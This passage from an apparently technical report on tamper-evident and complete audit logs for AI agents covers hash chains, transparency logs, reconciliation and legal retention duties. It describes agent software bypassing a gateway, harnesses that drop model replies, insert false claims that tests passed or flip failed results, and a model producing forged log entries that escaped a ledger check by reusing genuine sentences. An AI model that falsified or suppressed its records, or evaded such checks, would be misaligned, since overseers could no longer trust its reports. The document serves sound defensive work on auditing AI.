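The table pairs the chain with one addition at a time. "Unless recalculated" means the check detects the change unless the person who made it also recalculated the later hashes and, where necessary, renumbered the records. Only the person in the full-rewrite row has the signing key. An outside party holds the checkpoints and counts, which cover only the records made before they were issued.

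| Change | Chain alone | Signatures | Outside checkpoint | Sequence numbers | Signed counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited record | Unless recalculated | Yes | Yes | Unless recalculated | Unless recalculated |
| Deleted middle record | Unless recalculated | Yes | Yes | Unless recalculated | Yes |
| Reordered records | Unless recalculated | Yes | Yes | Unless recalculated | Unless recalculated |
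| Cut-off tail | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full rewrite by the log's controller | No | No | Yes | No | Only if the total changes |
| Event that never entered | No | No | No | Only if numbered before the loss | Only if counted before the loss |

Signatures and checkpoints do not detect an action that was left out of the log, because the omission changes neither the signed entries nor their checkpoints, which still verify. Zhao proves this formally and also cites an experiment in which an agent's own software kept a hash chain over its log. The chain flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications.

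### Numbering before or after the loss

If the program that stores the firm's queued records (the writer) also numbers them, the 970 records that made it through the queue run from 1 to 970 without a gap. The chain verifies, the signatures are valid, and a checkpoint taken at midnight matches. Even a signed count from the writer doesn't reveal the missing records, because the writer counted only the 970 that reached it.

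If the gateway numbers each decision before the record enters the queue, the log's numbering has gaps. Let *m* be the highest number in the log and *n* the number of surviving records. If the numbering starts at 1, *m* − *n* records numbered below *m* are missing. When the day's last record survives, this gives 1,000 − 970 = 30 missing records.

The formula does not count records lost after the last surviving one. If the day's last 4 records were among the 30 dropped, the highest surviving number is 996 and the log shows only 26 missing numbers. The other 4 become visible when record 1,001 arrives the next day. If the gateway signs a count of 1,000 decisions at midnight, the auditor can detect the missing 4 immediately.

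A restart can hide such a loss if the counter goes back to 1. Kelsey's format gives each period between restarts its own number, so a collector can tell them apart. But messages lost just before a restart can still go unnoticed if no signed block covers them. A gateway can avoid this by saving its counter to disk and continuing from the saved value after a restart.

Early numbering works only for events that reach the gateway. The script's 5 effects never received a number, so they leave no gap.

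The firm also has to choose where to compute the chain. If it does so before the queue, every dropped record breaks the chain, because the next record contains the missing record's hash. If the writer computes the chain after the queue, the chain stays intact and dropped records leave gaps only in the sequence numbers.

Numbering records before the queue and chaining them after it helps an auditor tell where a record was lost. A missing number in an intact chain suggests that the record was lost before it reached the writer, while a break in the chain at the missing number suggests damage to the stored log. Someone who can rewrite the chain could disguise a deletion as a queue loss, but a checkpoint from after the record was stored would expose the change.

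### What a gap can and cannot show

A gap shows that the gateway assigned a number and that no record with that number survives. The times of the records on either side help narrow down when the number was assigned. But the firm cannot tell from the gaps that 28 of the missing records were for allowed requests and 2 for refusals, or which tools the agent called. The gateway may not even have made a decision, because it could have assigned the number and then crashed.

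A gap in the chain can come from an overloaded queue, a crash, programs overwriting each other's records (as in Jing's tests) or deliberate deletion, and the chain doesn't show which. Sharif's draft requires verifiers to flag a broken chain as tampered with, but elsewhere it lists crashes and storage faults among the causes of a break, so "damaged" would be more accurate. The draft also requires the software to add an error record after a crash to document the gap, which helps if the software is trustworthy.

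An attacker can exploit this ambiguity. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) studies the *crash attack*, in which an intruder removes records and crashes the machine so that the loss looks like an accident. Blass and Noubir, who first described the attack, showed that all secure logging systems of the time were vulnerable to it. Their defence, SLiC, encrypts the log entries and shuffles their order in the file, making particular entries harder to pick out.

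Preventing routine losses of records also makes tampering easier to notice. Suppose the firm computes its chain before the queue, and overload breaks the chain several times a day. An employee who deletes an incriminating record adds one more break, which nobody is likely to investigate.

Commey's broker verifies the chain when it starts and refuses to extend a damaged log. Because the broker must add an authorization record before it runs any operation, a damaged log stops all operations until someone deals with the problem.

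### Keys that change after every record

An intruder who takes over the machine that signs the log can rewrite earlier records if the signing key never changes. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, prevent this by changing the key after each record. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999.

The logging machine starts with a secret key, A_0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record it extends the hash chain and computes a *message authentication code*, or MAC, over the new hash. A MAC is similar to a signature, except that the same secret key creates and checks it. The machine then computes the next key from the current one,

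A_{j+1} = H(A_j),

and permanently erases A_j. The calculation is easy to do forwards but infeasible to reverse. An intruder who arrives just after record 500 finds A_501, but cannot recover A_500 or any earlier key. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute all the keys and check the whole log.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives a short proof that an intruder without the key cannot alter a chain of MACs undetected. Suppose an altered log passes the check, and consider the first record that differs from the original. Everything before it is unchanged, so the intruder must have produced a valid MAC for an input that the honest machine never authenticated. A sound MAC makes that infeasible. The proof uses a fixed key, but the argument also applies to the earlier keys in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme.

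The intruder can still delete records but cannot replace them. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine finishes a log by writing a closing record and erasing the final key, so if there is no closing record, the end of the log may be missing. Until the log is closed, a shortened version can look valid. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) points out that in systems that store a readable MAC beside each record, the remaining records still match their MACs.

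*Accountability of Things* (2023) reviews some later schemes that instead use a single *aggregate* signature for the whole log. The machine updates this signature with every record and keeps no earlier value. An intruder who deletes the latest records would need the signature for the shorter log, but that signature no longer exists.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder controls the machine, the intruder can make it record anything. They also note that cryptography cannot prevent log entries from being deleted. It can only make the deletion detectable when the machine next contacts the trusted machine. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a paper printout.

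### Trees, auditors and witnesses

Changing keys over time protects old records from a later intruder, but the operator may be dishonest from the beginning, as *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes. Outside auditors then have to check the log regularly, which takes a lot of data with a plain chain. To confirm that an old record leads to today's hash, an auditor needs data about every record in between. In a log of 80 million records, that is 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

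Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, called the tree head in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. Suppose a log has eight records and an auditor wants to confirm that record 3 is among them. The logger supplies the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor starts with the hash of record 3 and combines it with these three hashes one at a time, in that order. If the final value matches the tree head, record 3 is in the log.

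This proof needs three hashes for eight records, and each doubling of the log adds one more hash. A log of 80 million records has about 27 levels. In the prototype, the proof for a randomly chosen record took about 3 KB. The prototype could add 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere.

The logger can also prove that a newer tree contains all the records of an older one, unchanged and in the same positions. This proof is short, so an auditor with yesterday's and today's tree heads can confirm that the log has only grown, without reading all of it.

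These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. If the logger knows that nobody will check a certain tree head, it can alter the records that tree head covers. It can also *fork* the log by showing different auditors different histories, each of which verifies on its own. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each tree head they receive to auditors, who compare them. This works only if at least one auditor is honest.

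A *transparency log* is a public log built on such a tree. In a witnessed log, independent parties called witnesses sign a new tree head only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If clients reject tree heads that lack enough of these signatures, the logger cannot maintain a fork unless enough witnesses cooperate.

Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of website certificates, return a signed promise to include each submitted certificate by a deadline. If the certificate doesn't appear in time, the holder of the promise can prove the omission. An agent gateway could give the user a similar promise before a record enters its queue. Like early numbering, this would expose a record dropped later, and the evidence would be outside the operator's control. This method would not cover an event for which the gateway never issued a promise.

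### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a chain, trees and outside checkpoints in a prototype for AI agents. It intercepts each tool call and records the proposed action, the policy's verdict, any human approval, what actually ran and the result. A single writer puts simultaneous calls in order and adds them to a chain. Every 100 events form a tree with top hash M_t. The system links each tree to the one before it by computing

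R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

and publishes R_t on a public blockchain, which serves as the checkpoint. The events themselves stay private.

In tests with 10,000 simulated events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and the more detailed records together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The added time is negligible compared with most tool calls. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the system had to sign the checkpoint. A production system could sign checkpoints in the background.

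Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At the lower price, the invented firm's ten checkpoints a day would cost about 2 cents. But if its 1,000 requests are spread evenly over the day, a batch takes 2.4 hours to fill, and until then an intruder could rewrite the records in it. A system with few requests should therefore publish checkpoints at fixed times as well as when a batch fills.

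The researchers tested four kinds of tampering at ten positions each:

| Tampering | Chain | Chain and trees | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, which has no successor containing its hash. The trees caught these because the system had already stored the event's hash when it completed the batch. Detecting a fork required a published checkpoint, which only the blockchain configuration had, so the test does not show that a blockchain works better than a transparency log or a timestamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the latter two may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree in advance on whom to trust.

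All the attacks changed events that the recorder had already received, so the 100% scores do not measure the log's completeness, which Bindschaedler and colleagues list as a non-goal. The links between batches reveal a missing batch, but the log alone cannot reveal an event that someone suppressed before it entered a batch. The recorder assigns the sequence numbers, so an event that never reaches it gets no number.

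The paper suggests adding attestation, which Omega also uses, so that an outsider could check that nobody had disabled the recording code. Attestation would make the recording code harder to bypass, but the prototype does not include it.

### HANSARD

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that tries to make omissions detectable as well. It places recorders outside the agents' control at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and handovers of work to another agent. Each recorder numbers the events on its own channel, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes tree heads to a transparency log.

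Numbering each channel separately lets an investigator tell what kind of entry is missing. If entry 212 is missing from the tool-call channel, the investigator at least knows that it concerned a tool call. The system raises an alarm as soon as entry 213 arrives, but this could take hours on a channel with little traffic, so regular signed counts would be a useful addition.

Sardianos and colleagues describe this as proof of completeness relative to a channel. That description is accurate only if the recorder numbers every event it receives. A faulty or dishonest recorder that skips an event before numbering it leaves no gap in the sequence. The design relies on recorders run by other organisations to expose such omissions, because their entries may contradict the incomplete log.

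An effect that passes through none of the five recording points leaves no gap either. The architecture therefore requires the operator to sign and publish a list of the recorded channels, and of any known unrecorded ones, before the agents start work. An investigator can then tell whether evidence has gone missing or the system was never designed to collect it.

Sardianos and colleagues have not built or tested HANSARD, which they describe as "an architecture, not a system". They leave open whether recording at all five points would be practical at production speed.

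## Testing whether the record is complete

An auditor can verify a hash chain using only the log. To test completeness, the auditor needs something to compare the log with, because a log that omits an event can be identical to one from a day when the event never happened.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao considers claims such as "a person approved every external email that the agent sent in March". An auditor checks such a claim with a rule that reads certain records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

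Suppose the auditor has only the log of the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it. The log lists two emails, *a* and *b*, both approved. At least two histories could have produced this log:

- The agent sent only *a* and *b*, so the claim is true.
- The agent also sent *c* without approval and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.

The log is the same whether or not the agent sent *c*, so the rule must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

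The argument works for a log of any length. We can take any history in which the claim is true and add an unapproved action that the audited party omits from the log. If the addition changes no independent record, the rule cannot distinguish the two histories, so no sound rule can return "supported". Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help, because they are the same in both histories.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter their records. The impossibility would still hold if the audited party could invent entries, since that would only give it more ways to mislead. The impossibility depends on requiring a sound rule, meaning one that is never wrong. An auditor who accepts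 a small chance of error can check a random sample, as financial auditors do, but Zhao leaves sampling aside.

### The fourth email

In Zhao's teaching example, the agent's log records three external emails with attachments. The log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but the mail gateway shows four such emails from the agent's account.

The gateway's record shows that the fourth email is missing from the agent's log, but not why. The agent may have sent it by a route that the log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the same account, in which case the email is not evidence of the agent's conduct. The verdict for this email is therefore "undecidable", even though the server that issues permissions has no permission covering it. The firm could have settled the question if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

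A different email in the example disproves the claim for the whole of March, however many other records are missing. The agent sent an attachment to an outside address after a user clicked to confirm it in the chat window. The firm's policy requires a server-issued permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, but the server's log has none. The gateway's log shows that the email was delivered, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it.

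The claim is therefore much easier to refute than to confirm. One authenticated violation is enough to refute it, but the auditor can confirm it only with records that would have revealed any violation.

Even the refutation depends partly on completeness, because the violation is a missing permission. If the server had lost its log for that hour, the permission might have existed. Zhao includes such a case, with the verdict "undecidable". The refutation also depends on the audited party inventing nothing, since only the agent's log identifies the agent as the sender. A firm has little reason to fabricate evidence against itself, but faulty or hijacked software might.

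### Twenty-eight falsified logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the *harness* falsifies an agent's log. The harness is the software that writes the log and passes messages between the model and its tools. For the test, they added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding assistant.

They then added a small piece of code that changed what aider wrote. In 14 runs, the code prevented aider from saving the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph at the end that the model had never produced, claiming that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

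The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, the result Zhao cites. The omitted reply never entered the chain, so its absence left no break. The false paragraph entered the chain like any other text, and its hash was correct.

A separate process also kept a ledger outside aider. It recorded every request to the model, every reply, and the programs started and files changed during the run. The researchers checked the log and the ledger for entries that appeared in one but not the other. All 14 omitted replies were in the ledger but not in the log, and all 14 false paragraphs were in the log but not in the ledger. The comparison raised no alarm on 28 unaltered aider logs.

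Reading a log closely was a poor substitute for testing whether it was complete. When asked whether each log was a faithful account, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 logs with an omission and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted more of the honest logs (11 of 14) than of the logs with an omission (8 of 14).

### Results on unfamiliar logs

The 28 falsified logs were an easy test because the researchers knew what was wrong with them. For a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs, in which three harnesses each attempted 14 coding tasks twice. They then removed, changed or added one item in copies of 66 logs. The comparison detected 64 of these alterations and found no invented text in the 84 original logs.

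It did find genuine omissions in 15 of the originals, all from SWE-agent, a research harness that accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent refuses the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It also omits calls that it refuses because of an invalid argument. In a full count, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9.0%) were missing from the logs, although nobody had tampered with them.

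The comparison needs a list of exceptions for each log format, because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the ledger. On an earlier set of 115 altered logs, the comparison caught 109 alterations. But with only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 originals. After they studied the logs and extended the list, only one false alarm remained.

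The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded. The check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. After a repair that limited such reuse, all 50 attempts in a second round failed, including 19 that repeated a genuine sentence. The stricter check also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

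All this evidence comes from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so it does not show how many false alarms agents would cause at a busy company.

### Reconciling the firm's 965 effects

*Reconciliation* means comparing a log with a record that someone else keeps. Looking up each log entry in the outside record tests whether the logged events occurred, and looking up each entry of the outside record in the log tests whether the log is complete.

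For the invented firm, the outside record is the receiving services' logs, which contain 965 effects. The gateway's log contains 932 authorization records. All 932 have a matching effect, so none is false. The other 33 effects have no authorization record.

| What happened | Number | In the services' logs | In the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, record kept | 932 | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed, record lost | 28 | Yes | No |
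| Bypassed the gateway | 5 | Yes | No |
| Refused, record kept | 38 | No | Yes |
| Refused, record lost | 2 | No | No |

The counts alone can't distinguish the 28 lost records from the 5 bypasses. The result would also be 33 if the gateway had lost no authorization records and the agent had bypassed it 33 times. The distinction matters because a larger queue might prevent lost records, but the firm has to close a route to stop the bypasses.

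If the gateway gave its decisions sequence numbers before they entered the queue, 30 of those numbers are missing from the log. Lost records can therefore explain at most 30 of the 33 unmatched effects, so at least 3 bypassed the gateway. To find the exact split, the firm needs a detail in the services' logs that identifies traffic from the gateway, such as its network address. With that detail, the firm could trace 28 of the unmatched effects to the gateway and 5 to the script.

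The 2 lost refusals left no effects to find. Once the firm has matched 28 of the 30 missing numbers to effects, it can infer that the other 2 were refusals, but only because every allowed request in this example succeeded. In a real system, they could also be allowed requests that failed. Confirming a refusal requires recording requests before they reach the gateway. Dai and colleagues' ledger could reveal SWE-agent's missing calls because it recorded the model's replies before the harness refused them.

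The firm has to match individual entries, not just totals. If the log also contained 10 false authorizations, the totals would be 965 and 942. They would differ by only 23, although 33 effects would still be missing from the log. Matching works best if both logs contain the same identifier for each request. Without one, two identical refunds on the same day are hard to tell apart.

If matching every effect is too expensive, the firm can check a sample. A random sample of 100 of the 965 effects has about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 33 unmatched ones. If only one effect were missing from the log, the chance of including it would be about 10%. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting widespread loss, but it would probably miss a single concealed action.

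### Comparing changes with approvals

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, uses reconciliation as a pass-or-fail test of a mediation layer. Let *D* be the changes that occurred during a run, each described by its operation and target, such as "delete, report.txt". Let *S* be the log entries for actions that the layer approved and that ran successfully, described in the same way. The layer passes if

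*D* = *S*,

where repeated items count separately.

An action that bypasses the layer adds an item to *D* but not to *S*. A false log entry, or an approved action that silently failed, adds an item to *S* but not to *D*. If the layer approves deleting one file and the agent deletes another, *D* and *S* each contain an item that the other lacks.

Metere ran the test 27,000 times on simulated agents working with 10 to 200 files. A fifth of the runs were clean, and the rest each contained one of four deliberate faults. The test made no mistakes. This is good evidence that the comparison works when the checker can observe every change, but in a real deployment, getting a reliable list of changes is the hard part. For example, two snapshots of a folder can show that a file has disappeared, but not that someone sent an email.

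The test cannot always identify the cause of a mismatch either. The checker in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) reports a bypass whenever some changes have no matching entry but every entry has a matching change. For the invented firm, that label would be wrong for 28 of the 33 unmatched effects. It would also be wrong for an action the layer approved but that failed partway, because the log marks it as unsuccessful and the test leaves it out of *S*. An auditor should therefore check failed and unresolved authorizations before concluding that an agent bypassed the layer.

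A layer can also pass the test when something has gone wrong. The comparison ignores content, so an approved change to the right file passes even if the agent wrote something harmful in it. Reading a secret and leaking it changes no file, so it goes undetected. Errors can also cancel out. If an approved deletion silently fails and an attacker deletes the same file, *D* and *S* match.

### What partial evidence can bound

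An auditor with an incomplete log may still be able to narrow down what could have happened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which one component judges each action, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out its decision. Each decision produces a signed record. Tallam claims that even a subset of these records soundly bounds the agents' behaviour.

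Let *E* be the full set of records and *E*′ the part that the auditor has. A reconstruction, Rec(*E*′), is a set of actions that may have taken place. It is sound if it includes every action that did. It should also become more precise as records are added, so if *E*′ is part of a larger set *E*″, then

Rec(*E*″) ⊆ Rec(*E*′).

With no records at all, the only safe reconstruction may be everything the agent was able to do.

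This works for the invented firm, whose log has 932 allowed requests, 38 refusals and 30 missing numbers. Each missing record could be for an allowed request or a refusal, and each allowed request has one effect, so between 932 and 962 effects passed through the gateway. The true number, 960, is within that range.

The bound does not hold for everything the agent did. The agent caused 965 effects, which is above the upper limit, because 5 of them bypassed the gateway and were never recorded. The full set *E* also omits those 5, so no reconstruction from its records can be expected to account for them.

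The claim therefore holds only if every action in scope produced a record and the surviving records are accurate. The auditor must also be able to tell when a record is missing, and must then allow for any action that could have produced it. Tallam requires a design to distinguish a missing record from the absence of an action, and includes identifiers that link related records. A link can reveal a missing record only if another record that mentions it survives.

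These conditions make the claim compatible with Zhao's proof. Zhao's result applies when someone could add a violation without changing any independent record. No one can do that if every action leaves either a record or a visible gap and the audited party can't alter that evidence. Even then, an auditor can confirm that every action complied only if every action that could account for the gaps would have complied.

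Tallam reports that the reconstruction was sound in all 1,000 synthetic workflows. In the same test, the reconstruction never shrank as records were added, but under the definition it should never grow. The test therefore does not establish that more evidence tightens the bound. Synthetic workflows also can't show whether a real deployment records every action.

### When a gateway is an independent writer

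A gateway's log can help test an agent's log, but whether the gateway's log is independent depends on whom the auditor is checking. In Zhao's example, the auditor is checking the agent and the team that runs it, while the IT department controls the mail gateway. The gateway's log counts as independent as long as the agent's team can't alter it. If a customer suspects the whole firm, the gateway's log is not independent, because the firm controls both logs. The customer then needs records from the receiving services or another outside party.

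Keeping records in separate software is not enough if the agent can write to them. In Dai and colleagues' original setup, the harness had a database login that would have let it add entries in the ledger's name. None of the harnesses did this, but the researchers later gave the harness and the ledger separate accounts. They also restricted the harness so that it could connect out only through the recording proxy. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, no outside connection succeeded.

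The ledger still belonged to the operator, so the researchers compared it with copies stored by the model's provider. All 708 model calls in those runs matched exactly. With two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so an outside record can also be incomplete.

An independent recorder must also capture results before the harness can alter them. In another experiment, the researchers set up a harness to change failed test results to passes before sending them to the model. The false results appeared in both the harness's log and the ledger of model traffic, so those two records agreed. A separate record of how each program had ended revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

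An independent gateway can still keep an incomplete log. The invented firm's gateway lost 30 records through overload, even though nobody interfered with it. It also had no record of the script's 5 requests. An auditor who checked the agent's own log against the gateway's would miss any action absent from both. To treat the gateway's log as complete, the auditor needs evidence that every relevant action had to pass through the gateway and that the gateway kept every record.

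Independent records appear to be rare. Dai and colleagues used language models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Overhead is probably not the main obstacle. Their proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call, and the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, or 1.08 times if it stored only what the comparison needed.

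## What the log can support for non-repudiation and retention

A firm may need its log long after the event, when a customer disputes a refund or a regulator asks for records. A dispute calls for *non-repudiation*, evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having made a statement or taken an action. A regulator may ask about *retention*, meaning whether the firm has kept the records it was required to keep. The invented firm's log has lost 30 of 1,000 records but passes verification, so it can still help with both.

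### Whom a signature binds

Suppose a customer complains that the firm's agent sent her $500 refund to a stranger. The log contains an authorization record for that refund, signed with the gateway's secret key. If only the firm had access to that key, it cannot credibly deny having stated that it allowed the refund.

The gateway's signature binds only the gateway. The gateway could have made up the agent's request, so the record doesn't prove that the agent sent one. It also doesn't prove that the user wanted the refund or that the payment service paid it.

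Control AU-10 in NIST's SP 800-53, on non-repudiation, calls for irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed the actions that the organisation has selected. An agent is such a process, so the evidence must link its actions to a person. NIST's explanation of the control treats sending, receiving and approving a message as separate actions. For one email, the firm may therefore need evidence from the user who approved it, the gateway that released it and the server that received it. A signature alone is not irrefutable evidence, because someone else may have used the key.

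Giving the agent its own key provides only limited support for non-repudiation. In Commey's system, each cell signs its requests, so the broker can tell them apart. But the operator sets up the cells and can usually reach their keys. A customer who distrusts the operator then has two signatures from the same party. An agent also can't pay compensation, so a dispute will depend on which person or firm controlled its key.

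### Keys, accounts and people

If ten engineers can read the file that holds the gateway's key, any of them could have signed the refund record. A hardware security module reduces this uncertainty because it is a device that signs data without revealing its key, so a thief can't copy the key. However, anyone who can send the module a request can still obtain a signature.

The firm might also claim that someone stole its key in June and forged the record. If an outside service timestamped the record in May, that excuse fails because the record existed before the theft.

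The message authentication codes in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme can't settle such a dispute, because anyone who can check a code could also have produced it. The trusted machine can use the codes to confirm that the log is genuine, but a court that trusts neither side can't rely on them.

Linking an approval to a person requires showing that the account's owner gave it. Zhao's proofs assume that the owner gave any approval from a signed-in account, but a colleague may know the password or find the computer unlocked. If people and agents share an account, its name doesn't establish whether a person acted.

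A click in the agent's chat window is even weaker evidence, because the agent's own software records it. Zhao cites an IETF draft on AI identity management, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The software must tie each one to a permission from a separate authorization server. In Zhao's example, one permission can list the hashes of several documents for the same recipient, so the user can approve a batch and still leave a precise record. The record still doesn't show what the user understood.

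### An operator that signs its own log

An operator that holds the signing key can sign a false record as easily as a true one, so its signed records are better evidence against it than for it. The customer can rely on a record that the firm allowed the refund to the stranger, because the firm had no reason to invent it, but has good reason to ask for other evidence if the log shows a refusal.

If the firm signs a record at the time of the decision, it is bound to that record from then on. If it signs only at retrieval, the record could have been changed before then, but the firm still can't supply a different version afterwards without contradicting itself.

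### Receipts from the other party

The firm needs a signed receipt from the payment service to hold the service to its account of a refund. A useful receipt contains a hash of the request, so that nobody can attach it to another refund, and specifies what the service did. A receipt that confirms only "request received", rather than "refund completed", leaves the service free to deny that it paid.

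The service may carry out the request and then decline to sign. A third party trusted by both sides could hold the request until the service signs for it, but that signature would show only that the request was delivered. An attacker's server has no reason to provide an honest receipt, so receipts work best between parties that expect to keep dealing with each other.

The firm can also send evidence to the services that receive its requests. Suppose its gateway attaches a signed authorization to every request it sends. The services would then hold 960 signed authorizations, including the 28 missing from the firm's own log, and the 5 requests from the script would arrive without one. The services have a reason to keep these records, because they may need to prove that the firm asked for a payment. Attaching the authorizations would therefore protect the evidence from failures in the firm's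 own logging.

### One signed record in a lossy log

An auditor can check each signature on its own, so the firm's 30 missing records do not weaken the signatures on the other 970. A customer with one signed authorization can hold the firm to it even if the rest of the log is lost.

Missing records can still change what a surviving one means. Suppose the gateway allows a refund at 10:00 and withdraws the permission at 10:05, but the queue drops the record of the withdrawal. The surviving record proves that the firm allowed the refund at 10:00, but not that the permission was still valid when the agent used it at 10:10.

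A missing record proves very little without separate evidence that the log is complete. The firm can't use the gap to show that it never paid a refund, and the customer can't use it to show that nobody approved the refund.

Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict on what the agent did. A contract could go further and treat any refund without an authorization record as unauthorized. That would settle who bears the loss when authorization is uncertain and give the firm a reason to keep better records, but it wouldn't establish what happened.

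### Creating, keeping and proving

Retention may involve a duty to create a record, a separate duty to keep it for some time, and a need to prove that it hasn't been altered. The queue dropped 30 records, which is a failure to create lasting records. If the firm deletes files after 50 days, it may not keep records long enough. If an employee edits a file, the firm still has the file but can't prove what it originally contained.

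A hash chain helps only with the proof, so the firm could keep a perfectly chained log for ten years and still have the same 30 gaps.

Proof also requires the firm to keep more than the log. To check a signature years later, an auditor needs the public key, evidence of whose key it was, and any notice that the matching private key had been stolen. A checkpoint lodged with an outside party is useful only if that party still has it.

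### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, separates the duty to create records from the duty to keep them. *Article 12 Record-keeping* (European Union, 2024) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. The article does not require a record of every tool call or set an acceptable rate of loss. A regulator could reasonably argue that a system that regularly drops relevant events under load falls short of the requirement.

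Two other articles cover log retention. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to *providers*, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. Article 26(6) of the same law (European Union (2024)) applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. Both groups must keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

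Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the invented firm rents its agent from a vendor that stores all the logs, the duty may fall mostly on the vendor. If the firm stores them itself, the 50 days of records in its five files are not enough. Six months of requests would produce about 183,000 records. At 2,000 bytes each, the upper end of Sharif's estimate for a typical record, they would take up about 370 MB, so storage is hardly an obstacle.

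None of these articles requires hash chains or signatures. A provider could comply with the six-month rule using an ordinary file and then have difficulty proving that nobody had edited it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

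A system is not high-risk just because it is an agent. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under Annex III, but one that issues refunds probably wouldn't.

The same regulation lets the European Commission's AI Office order some companies to retain any data it considers necessary to assess compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office has up to five years to act on an infringement, but a provider may be free to delete its logs after six months, and a retention order cannot recover deleted data. A provider that expects a dispute would be wise to keep its logs longer.

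### Open-ended and fixed periods

NIST's control on retention, AU-11, lets each organisation decide how long to keep audit records, provided the period is long enough to support later investigations and meet its legal and internal requirements. An optional addition calls for measures to keep old records retrievable, since a file is of little use if no available software can read it. An organisation that chose 60 days could satisfy the wording of AU-11 if no law required more, but it would have deleted the relevant logs before a discovery that came after 72 days, as Anthropic's did.

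The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 is much stricter, but it covers only certain records of securities brokers and dealers. These firms must keep core transaction records for six years and business communications for three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. If an agent emails a broker's customers about their investments, the broker would normally have to keep those emails. It may also have to keep the gateway's log, depending on what the log contains.

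The rule also gives a broker two ways to preserve electronic records as proof. It can store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase or, since 2023, keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which it can recreate the original. Its system must also automatically verify that the storage process is complete and accurate. This check covers only records that reach storage, so it would not reveal an email that the agent sent without creating a record.

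### Erasing a record from a chain

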